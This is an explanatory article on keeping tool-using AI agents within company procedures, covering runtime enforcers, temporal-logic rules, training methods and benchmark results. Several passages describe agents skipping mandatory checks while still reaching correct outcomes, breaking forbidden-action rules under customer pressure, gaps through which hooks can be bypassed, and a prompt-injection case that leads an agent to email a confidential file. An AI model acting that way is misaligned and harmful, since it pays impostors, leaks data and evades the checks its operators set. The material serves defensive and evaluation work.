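# Runtime Enforcement and Training for Procedural Compliance in Tool-Using AI Agents

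## Procedures, tool calls and the two ways to secure compliance

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and lets it choose which to use and when. Tools are ordinary software functions that do things like look up an order, send an email or pay out money. Companies use agents for work that staff used to do from a manual, such as customer service, travel booking and insurance claims. The manual usually specifies not only the result but also which checks come first and what an employee may never do, and the same rules apply to an agent that takes over the job.

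Developers have two broad ways to make an agent follow a procedure. They can add software that checks each action the model tries to take and blocks those that break the procedure, or they can train the model further until it follows the procedure by itself. They can also do both. Developers choosing between them would want to know how much each method helps, whether it also helps on tasks nobody prepared for, and whether an agent that behaved well under supervision still does so when the supervision is removed.

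### How an agent calls a tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an exchange in which the developer's program, not the model, runs the tools. The program sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a specification of its arguments. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as issue_refund(order 12, $80). The program runs the function and sends the whole conversation back with the result added. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of making another call.

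The software that drives this loop is the harness. It may only pass messages back and forth, but it can also track progress, guide the workflow or check the work. Since most calls have to pass through it, it is the natural place for a check. However, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually sees those calls only after they have run. OpenAI's *Function calling* notes that a single reply can contain several calls, which also complicates checking. If one reply asks for an identity check and a refund together, the model asked for the refund before it could know whether the identity check had succeeded.

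An agent's trace is the ordered list of calls it makes, with their arguments and results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as the function's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. The trace excludes the model's written reasoning, so if an agent writes a paragraph about the importance of checking identity but never makes the check, the trace will contain no identity check.

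### The refund agent

Consider an online shop whose agent handles refund requests under four rules:

- Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund.
- Never waive a fee.
- Refund the exact order total.
- Log the case before finishing.

Customer 7 asks for a refund on order 12. In a compliant trace, get_order(order 12) returns a total of $80, verify_identity(customer 7) returns a confirmation, issue_refund(order 12, $80) pays the money, log_case(order 12) files the record, and the agent finishes. The agent also has a waive_fee tool, which it does not call.

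This small example covers most of what makes procedures awkward. The identity rule concerns both the order of calls and their results, so an agent that runs the check, gets a failure and pays anyway has still broken the rule, even though it made its calls in the right order. The rule on amounts depends on a number that the agent learns only during the task. The logging rule is an obligation, which the agent violates by stopping before it has logged the action rather than by making any single call.

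### A right answer from a wrong procedure

Suppose the agent looks up order 12, pays the customer $80, logs the case and finishes without verifying who the customer was. If the customer was genuine, the right person was paid. The run would then get full marks on a test that compares the final state of the shop's database with the expected one, even though the agent would also have paid an impostor.

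Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success, meaning that the agent reaches the correct end state but violates a mandatory constraint. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a milder case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A customer with seven flight reservations suspects that some are duplicates. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieves the reservations, points out the clashes and cancels the two that the customer picks. The run receives the top score of 1.0, based on the final database and what the agent told the customer. But the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message four times, which its instructions forbid. It also never looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. The second objection is weaker because the confirming step came from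 a plan generated by the researchers' checking tool, not from a quoted airline rule. It is still a sensible step when a cancellation can fail silently.

An agent can also be right from memory or by luck. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs that give the same answer to a question about a codebase, one after searching and reading the files, the other without any tool calls. The run that relied on memory will go wrong without warning once the code differs from what the model remembers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentOrca* that an agent may also guess correctly whether to carry out a transaction while skipping the checks on which the decision depends. Their benchmark therefore inspects the sequence of calls as well as the final database.

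Procedural compliance is the degree to which a trace obeys the required steps, order, branches and prohibitions, whether or not the final answer is right. An agent can follow all four rules and still refund the wrong order. This definition is narrower than the standard of Cao and colleagues, who also count what the agent tells the user. An agent that invents a refund policy in conversation fails their test even if its trace is fully compliant.

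### Where the rules can act

The easiest way to give the agent the shop's rules is to put them in the prompt. The developer writes them in plain language, and the model reads them at every step. But nothing forces the model to follow them, and long policies take up space in every request. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the agent gets its constraints as text, and the researchers judge it against the same constraints, which a parallel system holds as executable checks.

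An enforcer is the part of the harness that applies such checks while the agent is running, inspecting each proposed call and blocking or correcting it if necessary. Reinforcement learning researchers call the same device a shield. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a developer register a hook, a small function that receives the tool's name and arguments just before a call. The hook can allow the call, deny it and give the model a reason, refer it to a person, or rewrite the arguments. According to the documentation, a hook that guards the file-editing tools does not run when the model changes the same file with a shell command. If a hook crashes, the call goes on to the normal permission check unless the developer has configured crashes to block it.

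The first of those gaps also exists at the shop, where a check on issue_refund does not cover a second tool that grants store credit. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends placing validation next to the tool that has the side effect, because checks on an agent's input or output do not cover every call in between. For sensitive actions, it offers human approval, in which the run pauses before the tool executes and resumes from the same point once someone has approved or rejected the call.

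If an enforcer only refuses a call, the model has to work out what it did wrong. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that adds advice. It names the missing prerequisite when it blocks a premature call and offers corrected arguments when the arguments are wrong. It also refuses the call that ends the session while a required step is outstanding. With the refund agent, it would answer issue_refund(order 12, $95) with the corrected amount, $80, and would not let the agent finish until log_case had succeeded.

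Some rules need no separate enforcement because tools can be designed so that the model cannot break them. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the program already has. If the order is on file, submit_refund() can take no arguments, and the code can supply the order number. If the code also supplied the amount, the model could not break the shop's third rule, and removing waive_fee from the tool list would prevent it from breaking the second. This approach works less well as procedures gain more branches, because the same tool may be right in one branch and wrong in another.

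Finally, the developer can train the model to follow the rules by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training makes the model more likely to propose the right call but does not guarantee it, and no software intercepts a wrong call before it runs.

### What training does

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good behavior, here complete traces of correctly handled refunds, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those examples piece by piece. Because the model learns by imitating these examples, training does not reward a different trace that obeys the rules equally well.

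In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The score, called the reward, can be anything a program can compute, including the share of a procedure's rules that a trace satisfies.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt is judged against the others. Elkoussy and Perez use 16 attempts per task. In the standard version, an attempt with reward r gets the weight (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If four refund attempts score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75, so training encourages the behavior in the best attempt, discourages the behavior in the worst and has no effect on the middle two.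 When all attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from that task. This can happen when the task is easy or when it is so hard that every attempt gets the same low score.

Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (m by r) and A (r by n), and the model uses W + BA, up to a scaling factor, in place of W. With m = n = 2,048 and r = 8, this means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The rank, r, limits how complicated a change the add-on can make.

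Whether that limit matters for procedures seems to depend on the kind of training. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that teaching a branching procedure by example requires changes too widely spread for a small adapter to hold. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer*, LoRA matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning even at small ranks, because reinforcement learning gives the model little information to store. Both positions can be true, so a weak result from LoRA on imitated traces should not count against training in general. The limit may even be useful. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) study in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* whether it keeps a model from drifting far from its original behavior during GRPO.

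### Following any procedure, or knowing one by heart

A developer can train a model to follow whatever procedure the prompt states. The developer trains it on many procedures, each written out in the prompt, and hopes it learns to do what the text requires in general. If a shop then decides that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, someone edits the prompt instead of retraining the model.

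Alternatively, the developer can train the model to memorize one procedure. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the goal as M(q, I, P) ∼ M(q, I), where M is the model, q the user's request, I the general instructions and P the policy document. The model should behave the same when P is removed. In practice, they leave a short identifier in its place so that the model can recall the right policy among several. They want to shorten prompts, because policies in commercial prompts can already reach about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a related method, context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce, without a text, the outputs it would have given with that text.

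In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) move the procedure entirely out of the prompt and into the model's weights. They draw the procedure as a flowchart, have a large model write conversations that follow its paths, fine-tune a small model on them, and run that model with a one-line prompt. Changing the flowchart requires retraining, which they say takes 30 to 50 minutes.

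A high compliance score means something different in each case. A model that has memorized the shop's refund rules may be useless to another shop, and it may keep applying the old rules after the prompt states new ones. Liu and colleagues test for this second problem with policy override and policy substitution. A model with the general skill needs to have the procedure in its context.

Internalization is the broader term for a model learning, through training, to make decisions that outside software or instructions used to supply. One example is memorizing a policy document. A model may also learn to verify identity before proposing a refund, after the enforcer has blocked each refund it proposed too early.

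### The comparison that would answer the question

To separate the effects of enforcement and training, a researcher needs to test the same model before and after training, each time with the enforcer off and on.

| | Enforcer off | Enforcer on |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained model** | U0: how well the model follows the procedure from the prompt alone | U1: what enforcement achieves without training |
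| **Trained model** | T0: whether trained conduct holds up unsupervised | T1: whether both together do better than either alone |

U1 − U0 measures the effect of enforcement alone, and T0 − U0 measures the effect of training alone. T1 − T0 shows how much the enforcer adds once the model is trained. If that difference is near zero, the shop might consider switching the enforcer off, although a test of a few hundred refunds could easily miss a rare and expensive mistake. If the shop plans to keep the enforcer regardless, T1 − U1 shows whether adding training is worth paying for.

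Compliance alone is a poor measure in the right-hand column. If the enforcer blocks every unverified refund, none will appear in the traces whatever the model attempts, so both versions score perfectly on that rule. It is more informative there to measure how many calls the enforcer had to block and how often the customer still got the refund.

All four cells need tests on both familiar and unseen tasks. A familiar task uses the same refund procedure with new customers and orders. An unseen task uses a procedure absent from training, such as one for changing a delivery address. The trained model must handle the unseen task without further training, but the enforcer has nothing to check until someone supplies rules for address changes. A fair test should therefore include those rules and count the work needed to supply them.

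How the model was trained also matters. If the enforcer was running during training, T0 is a withdrawal test, meaning that it evaluates the model without support it had in training. The blocks may have taught the model good habits, or, if blocked calls carried no penalty, the model may have learned to propose refunds at once and wait for correction. To isolate the effect of having the enforcer present during training, the researcher needs another model trained for just as long without it.

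Published experiments can leave cells of the table empty. In their one comparison that holds the model fixed, Dennis and colleagues compare a trained model running alone with its untrained version under software that feeds it instructions at every turn. If this guidance counts as enforcement, the comparison is T0 against U1, so training and enforcement change at the same time. Elkoussy and Perez switch enforcement on and off for seven untrained models and train an eighth, so their main experiments cover U0, U1 and T0, but not all three for any one model.

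## Theory: what a check can enforce and what a model can learn

Before an enforcer can apply the rules in the shop's policy manual, someone has to restate them as conditions that a program can test against a trace. The form of a condition determines whether the program can prevent a violation or only record it afterwards.

### Writing the rules as logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. The standard version assumes a system that runs forever, but a refund case ends, so the version that suits it is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define its operators by position in the trace. Let φ and ψ be conditions that are true or false at each step. Then, at step i:

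- "always φ" is true if φ holds at every step from i to the end.
- "eventually φ" is true if φ holds at step i or at some later step.
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every step from i up to the one before j.

The fee rule becomes "always not waive_fee" and the logging rule becomes "eventually log_case". The identity rule becomes "not issue_refund weak until confirmed", where "confirmed" is true at a step in which verify_identity returns a confirmation. "Weak until" is also true if the left-hand condition holds to the end of the run. The rule needs this because ordinary "until" is false for any run in which the confirmation never comes, including one where the agent rightly declines to pay.

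The rule on amounts compares a number in one call with a number in another, but LTLf has only true-or-false conditions. AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, adds variables that range over values in the trace. Its checker collects the values, substitutes each into the formula and evaluates each result. The identity rule also needs a variable if a session can involve several customers. Without one, confirming customer 7's identity would also allow a refund to customer 8.

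Business-process researchers have written company procedures in this style since 2007, using a modeling language called DECLARE. A flowchart is closed: it lists the permitted paths and rules out everything else. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes DECLARE as open. A model is a set of LTLf constraints on tasks, and staff may do the work in any way that satisfies all of them. Under such a model, a refund agent could look up the order before or after the identity check, or look it up twice, even though nobody drew those paths. But if the author forgets a constraint, the agent is free to do what the author meant to forbid.

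### Violations that nothing can repair

To check a constraint while a case is still running, De Giacomo and colleagues translate its formula into a finite automaton, a machine that changes state at each step and ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. The current state and the states reachable from it give one of four verdicts: the constraint is satisfied or violated, either permanently or temporarily. A verdict is permanent if no continuation of the trace can change it.

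After the refund agent looks up order 12, the fee rule is temporarily satisfied, because the agent could still waive a fee. The logging rule is temporarily violated, because the agent has not logged the case but still can. If the agent now pays before it has a confirmation, the identity rule is permanently violated.

A trace up to that point is a bad prefix, meaning that every possible continuation of it violates the rule. Safety rules forbid something, and every trace that violates one has a bad prefix. Liveness rules require something to happen eventually, and they have no bad prefixes because some continuation can always satisfy them. The shop's rules on identity, fees and amounts are safety rules, and its logging rule is a liveness rule.

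Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. "Call verify_identity exactly once" has a safety part that forbids a second call, which the agent can't undo, and a liveness part that requires a first call, which the agent can still make later. A deadline can turn an obligation into a safety rule. If the agent must log the case within five calls of the refund, then a refund followed by five other calls is a bad prefix, and an enforcer can refuse the fifth call unless it is log_case.

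De Giacomo and colleagues also write constraints that take effect when another constraint is permanently violated, which they call compensation constraints. At the shop, if an unverified refund got past the enforcer, a compensation constraint could require the agent to alert a supervisor. They express these constraints in LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf and can describe the monitoring state of another formula. LDLf has the same computational complexity as LTLf.

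### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to violate a policy. Schneider showed that, because the monitor has no information about future steps or other possible runs, any policy it enforces must meet three conditions. First, whether a run violates the policy must depend on that run alone. Second, if a run violates the policy, every continuation of that run must violate it too, because the program might stop before a later step could repair the violation. Third, every violation must occur within a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only stop runs can enforce only safety properties.

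One of Schneider's examples resembles the refund case. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting. The condition about single runs also excludes some rules a shop might want. For example, no single run can violate a requirement to approve refunds at the same rate for two groups of customers.

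A monitor also cannot enforce some safety rules. A 60-second limit on a customer's wait is a safety rule, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps is enforceable, because the monitor can stop the program from taking more steps. The monitor must also cover every way of performing the forbidden action. At the shop, a second tool for store credit opened a gap in that coverage.

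A monitor can easily satisfy a safety rule by blocking too much. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), therefore require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. It is sound if every run it allows through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that blocks every refund is sound with respect to the identity rule but not transparent.

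Monitors can do more than stop a program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes insertion automata, which add actions, suppression automata, which drop an action and let the program continue, and edit automata, which do both. Under the paper's strict definition of enforcement, an edit automaton can still enforce only safety properties if the program can take any actions in any order and exit without warning. If every run ends with a stop event, the monitor can wait for that event and insert any missing actions. Bauer and colleagues suggest adding a stop event before the program exits and treating a timeout as a stop event.

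The 2005 paper drops the requirement that a monitor pass on each permitted action as soon as it arrives. An edit automaton can then hold actions back, let the program continue as if they had happened, and release them together once the whole sequence is compliant, much as a database commits a transaction. For runs that end, it can enforce any rule that a program can decide, provided that a run with no actions counts as compliant. One of the paper's examples, that any run with at least one action must eventually perform an audit, is nearly the same as the shop's logging rule.

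However, the scheme suits tool-using agents badly. Ligatti and colleagues concede that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply. An enforcer cannot simulate an order lookup either, because the agent needs the real total to continue. It could hold back a payment until the agent logs the case, but not if the log entry needs the payment's reference number. Editing also makes monitors harder to combine. Several of Schneider's stopping monitors can run together and enforce all their policies, but an action that one edit automaton inserts may violate another's policy.

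### Refusing to close an unlogged case

The stop event suggests a simpler way to ensure that the shop logs the case. The shop can replace "eventually log_case" with "not finish, weak until log_case", where finish is the call that closes the case. This is a safety rule because once finish comes before log_case, no later event can undo the violation. The enforcer refuses finish until log_case has succeeded, as the MENTOR enforcer does while any step is outstanding.

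For this to work, the harness must be able to stop the model from ending the run, but a final answer is not a tool call. The developer can add a finish tool, or have the harness treat the final answer as a proposed call that it can reject so the model continues working.

The replacement is weaker than the original because it guarantees a log entry only for cases that close. After the money has gone out, the agent may run out of allowed calls or the program may crash before the entry is written. The harness can then follow Bauer and colleagues' suggestion, treat the timeout as a stop event and write the entry itself. It can copy the order number and the amount from the trace but may not be able to supply the agent's reason for approving the refund. Bauer and colleagues describe a similar limit for a monitor that would need someone's private key to sign a document.

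The developer also has to provide a fallback for when log_case itself is broken, such as handing the case to a person. Elkoussy and Perez warn that terminating a run partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

The technique is suitable only for obligations that the agent can still meet late in the run. If the shop made the identity check a precondition of `finish` instead of `issue_refund`, the agent could pay an impostor, then run the check and close the case. A precondition should be placed on the earliest call that would do damage if the agent had skipped the required step.

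### Scoring a finished run

An enforcer gives a verdict on one call at a time. To grade a finished run, Elkoussy and Perez use a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the shop assigns a weight of 3 to "identity before refund", 2 to "no fee waiver", 3 to "case logged" and 1 to "exact amount", for a total of 9. Each run below is correct except for the fault in the first column.

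| Run | Score | Bad prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Pays before confirming identity | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 | Yes, at issue_refund |
| Never logs the case | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 | No |
| Waives a fee | 1 − 2/9 = 0.78 | Yes, at waive_fee |
| Pays $95 instead of $80 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 | Yes, at issue_refund |

The top two runs get the same score, but an enforcer could have stopped the premature payment when the agent proposed it. The missing log entry becomes a definite violation only when the run ends, unless the shop has made logging a precondition of finishing. The score also measures harm only to the extent that the author of the rules builds it into the weights. Elkoussy and Perez say that the weights strongly affect the score and that the formalism does not determine them.

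An agent that finishes without making any calls also gets 0.67. It violates only the logging rule, because none of the four rules requires a refund. AgentLTL's ready-made condition Before(verify_identity, issue_refund) compares the first occurrence of each call and is false if either is missing. Using it as the identity rule lowers the idle agent's score to 1 − 6/9 = 0.33, which seems fairer. But it also lowers the score from 1 to 0.67 for an agent that correctly declines the refund after a failed identity check and logs the case.

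In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, a program derives the rules for each task from a correct reference run and sorts them into six layers. The last column below follows from their definitions.

| Layer | What the rule requires | Weight | Bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, branching | The tool for the right branch and not the one for the wrong branch | 2 | Yes for a wrong tool, no for a missing one |
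| L2, arguments from the prompt | Some call to the tool with the stated arguments | 1.5 | No |
| L3, overall sequence | All the required calls in order, with other calls allowed in between | 4 | No |
| L4, pairwise order | One particular call before another | 3 | Yes, once the later call comes first |
| L5, call counts | An exact number of calls to a tool | 3 | Yes for too many, no for too few |
| L6, exact arguments | Arguments equal to those in the reference run, including computed values | 1 | Unclear |

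L6's definition leaves unclear whether the rule applies to a fixed position in the trace or to any matching call. In the first case a wrong argument cannot be corrected, while in the second the agent can try again. L6 has a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later computed argument wrong. L3, L4 and L5 together account for about 73% of the benchmark's weight.

L3 has the highest weight. It has no bad prefix, because an agent can always start the sequence again. If the refund agent pays, checks identity and then pays a second time, its trace contains a check followed by a payment, which satisfies the sequence rule. L4 catches the wrong order because it compares first calls, and L5 catches the second payment.

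Two rules can also become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied alone. Suppose the shop requires exactly one refund and the full sequence in order. If the agent pays the refund too early, it can still satisfy either rule, but not both. AgentLTL's published algorithm would miss this because it checks the rules one at a time, but an automaton built from both rules together would detect it.

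Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if it has at least one bad prefix. By that definition L1 and L5 are enforceable, although a runtime check can settle only half of each. Their experiment does not fit the definitions well, since most of its blocks came from L2 and L3 and none from L4. The check they ran was probably stricter than the written rules.

### What a trained model can add

Training does not guarantee compliance on any single run, and even a small failure rate adds up over many runs. If a trained agent obeys the identity rule 99.9% of the time, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a year should expect about ten unverified payments. Testing may not reveal these failures, since 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. An enforcer that has the right rule and controls every payment route blocks all unverified payments.

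A model can learn to anticipate problems that the enforcer catches too late. Suppose log_case requires the customer's reason for the return, and customers tend to leave the chat as soon as they have their money. An agent that pays before asking has broken no rule, so the enforcer allows the payment. When the agent tries to finish, the enforcer refuses, but by then the customer has left. Under the formula, the run was still repairable after the payment because some continuation contains a log entry, but in practice the agent could no longer get the reason it needed to log the case. A model trained on whole cases could learn to ask first. If its training rewards the score of the complete trace, the missing log entry lowers the reward even though no single call was wrong.

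Enforcers could have some of this foresight too. A developer who knows about the departing customers can make the question a precondition of the refund, or give the enforcer a model of how customers behave. Schneider observed that information about future or alternative runs would make an enforcement mechanism more powerful, but left open how much. However, someone has to anticipate the problem or build the model, whereas an agent might learn this foresight from training examples.

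### When a model can absorb what a harness computes

A harness may do more than check calls. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) studies harnesses that call a model many times, store information between calls and use earlier answers to choose the next question. The paper examines whether a student model trained on transcripts of this process can match its performance without the harness.

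Their proof concerns the task of deciding whether a route leads from point s to point t in a directed graph, a set of N points with one-way arrows between some of them. Inside the harness, the model only has to determine whether a particular arrow exists, which is a table lookup. The harness starts at s, queries the model to find which points the arrows from there lead to, adds them to a list of visited points and repeats this from each new point until it finds no more. This takes at most N² queries and memory proportional to N. The student receives the whole graph and has to answer without the harness.

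Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute. These circuits have a fixed depth, a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input, and gates that can take a majority vote. Adding a chain of written reasoning does not extend this limit if the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input size n, because the number of possible chains is then polynomial in n and a circuit can test them all in parallel with two extra layers. The path problem is complete for the class NL, so a TC⁰ circuit that solved it would yield one for every problem in NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no student of this kind can answer correctly for every graph.

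The theorem limits what a model can represent, so changing the training data or method would not get around it. But it covers all inputs as graphs grow without limit, so a student could still be right about most graphs, or about every graph up to a certain size. Its assumptions also exclude deeper networks and longer chains of reasoning, so they may not hold for an agent that reasons at length before each call.

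Experiments support this. Gai and colleagues trained small students on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on strings of matching brackets. Students the same size as the model inside the harness, 0.68 million parameters, performed worse than the search harnesses however the researchers varied the data and the length of training. Larger students narrowed the gap, and on Sokoban the largest outperformed a harness that backtracks from unpromising moves. On competition mathematics, a harness that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times reached 43.6% accuracy, while a student of the same size leveled off near 36%. Raising the LoRA rank added only 2.2 percentage points, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. All these students learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning might give different results.

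Checking a procedural rule is much easier than searching a graph. De Giacomo and colleagues note that LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic can express about finite traces, and circuits simpler than TC⁰ can evaluate any fixed formula of that kind. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning when a refund is premature. It is more relevant to planning, because deciding whether any series of calls still leads to a compliant finish is a path problem. A refund procedure with a dozen states is small enough to memorize, but the search becomes harder as the number of branches grows.

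The paper's most enforcer-like harness deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker finds an error, then lets the model try again. With a perfect checker, it produced valid strings 99.6% of the time on the familiar mix of bracket types and 87.3% on a shifted mix. A student model of the same size, trained to decide on its own when to backtrack, reached 96.6% on the familiar mix but only 54.3% on the shifted one, below the original model's 65.0% without any harness. When a quarter of the student's training data came from the shifted mix, it reached 67.7% there, still about 20 points below the harness.

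## Tests of systems that check each tool call against a policy

Researchers usually test an enforcer by running the same untrained model on the same tasks with and without it, which gives the difference U1 − U0. Mistakes in translating the written policy into rules affect everything the enforcer does.

### From a policy document to guard code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from IBM Research that automates this translation. First, a language model reads the policy document and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and lists the conditions that must hold before each tool runs. It quotes the passages that support each condition, searches again for conditions it missed, splits compound conditions into single ones and merges duplicates. It sets aside conditions that a program could not check from the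 call's arguments, the conversation and earlier calls. For each remaining condition, it writes examples of compliant and non-compliant requests. An expert can then correct the list.

The researchers tried this on the airline policy of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Under that policy, a customer can cancel a flight within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has canceled it. Otherwise, a customer with an economy ticket needs travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation. All these conditions attach to the tool cancel_reservation. In one sample violation, a customer without insurance wants to cancel an economy ticket 36 hours after booking it.

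Next, ordinary software generates a code skeleton with an empty guard function for each tool. A language model turns the sample requests into tests, fills in the functions, and revises them until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. When the agent is running, the harness calls the guard just before the tool. The guard can read the arguments and the conversation, and it can use read-only tools, for instance to check how many seats are left. If a condition fails, the guard blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent, which has to revise its plan.

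Both translation steps introduce errors. The researchers compared the models' lists of conditions for the 14 airline tools with a list they made themselves. GPT-4o, which did best overall, found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it picked were correct. To check the code, the researchers wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change data. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from the researchers' list passed 82% of the tests on average, and those it wrote from GPT-4o's list passed 75%. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. The researchers attribute this to faulty code that kept a guard from finishing, which in use would block legitimate customers.

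These guards helped even though they were imperfect. Zwerdling and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each of the 22 airline tasks (out of 50) in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They counted a run as successful if the final database was correct. With the guards, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks on which all ten runs succeeded rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action and asking it to reconsider raised that number only to 6.

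However, the choice of tasks favors the guards. The researchers give no results for the other 28 tasks, in which a faulty guard could block a request that the policy allows. They also do not report how much time the guards add. And since a guard runs only when the agent proposes a call, it cannot stop the agent from wrongly refusing a cancellation the customer is entitled to.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

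AgentSpec, a rule language from 2025, gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund agent, the trigger could be a call to issue_refund, the condition a missing identity confirmation, and the response a rejection. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that such rules cannot refer to data held by the tools, such as who owns an order. Rules in their own system, Agent-C, can use this data. For example, one rule for an online shop allows the agent to open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the database lists that customer as the order's owner.

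Agent-C translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into a single logical formula. It passes the formula to a solver, a program that checks whether any values can make it true. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call. Because the formula contains all the rules, Agent-C can also catch conflicts between them that AgentLTL would miss because it checks each rule separately.

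Agent-C can also act earlier than the other systems. A language model writes a call token by token, assigning a probability to every possible next token. When developers run the model themselves, Agent-C can check a partly written call, back up to the point where it went wrong and choose another likely continuation. If the refund agent started to write the wrong amount, Agent-C could replace the amount and keep the rest of the call. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts their models again. If the model produces no compliant call within a set number of tries, Agent-C issues an error message.

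Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on all 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, running each task three times. They compared it with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a second language model that reviews each call against the written policy. The table shows their results for agents running on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules throughout.

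| | Retail: kept the rules | Retail: completed | Airline: kept the rules | Airline: completed | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

The researchers prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks the formal rules, so its 100% compliance mostly confirms that the software works and is little evidence of whether those rules match the policy. The completion rates are more informative, although some of their rise comes from how completion is defined: an unguarded agent fails if it does the job but breaks a rule on the way. AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C did. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, so AgentSpec might do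 better still with rules written by its own developers.

Letting Agent-C back up within a call seems worth the extra effort. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it completed 42.1% of retail tasks when it could back up and 36.5% when it had to reject whole calls. Backing up also discarded far less text, about 18 tokens per agent run instead of 257.

Stronger models gain less from enforcement on ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail rules in 93.0% of runs without enforcement, and Agent-C raised its completion rate from 76.5% to 80.5%. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 70% to 100% but completion only from 42.0% to 43.5%, so most of the runs it made compliant still failed for other reasons. The benefit was larger when customers tried to break the rules. In 17 retail scenarios written to test this, Sonnet carried out the forbidden action 29% of the time without an enforcer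 and never with Agent-C.

### Tracking what influenced a call

Some rules depend on where information came from as well as on the order of calls. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to an outsider. It then reads a confidential file and proposes an email. The policy permits both reads and the use of the email tool, but together they could leak confidential data.

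*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE for such cases. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. The rules are written in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from recorded ones. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and a similar pair of rules tracks confidential data. Another rule denies any email to an outsider if the email is both tainted and confidential. In five trials with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent a secret file every time, while an agent under FORGE never did.

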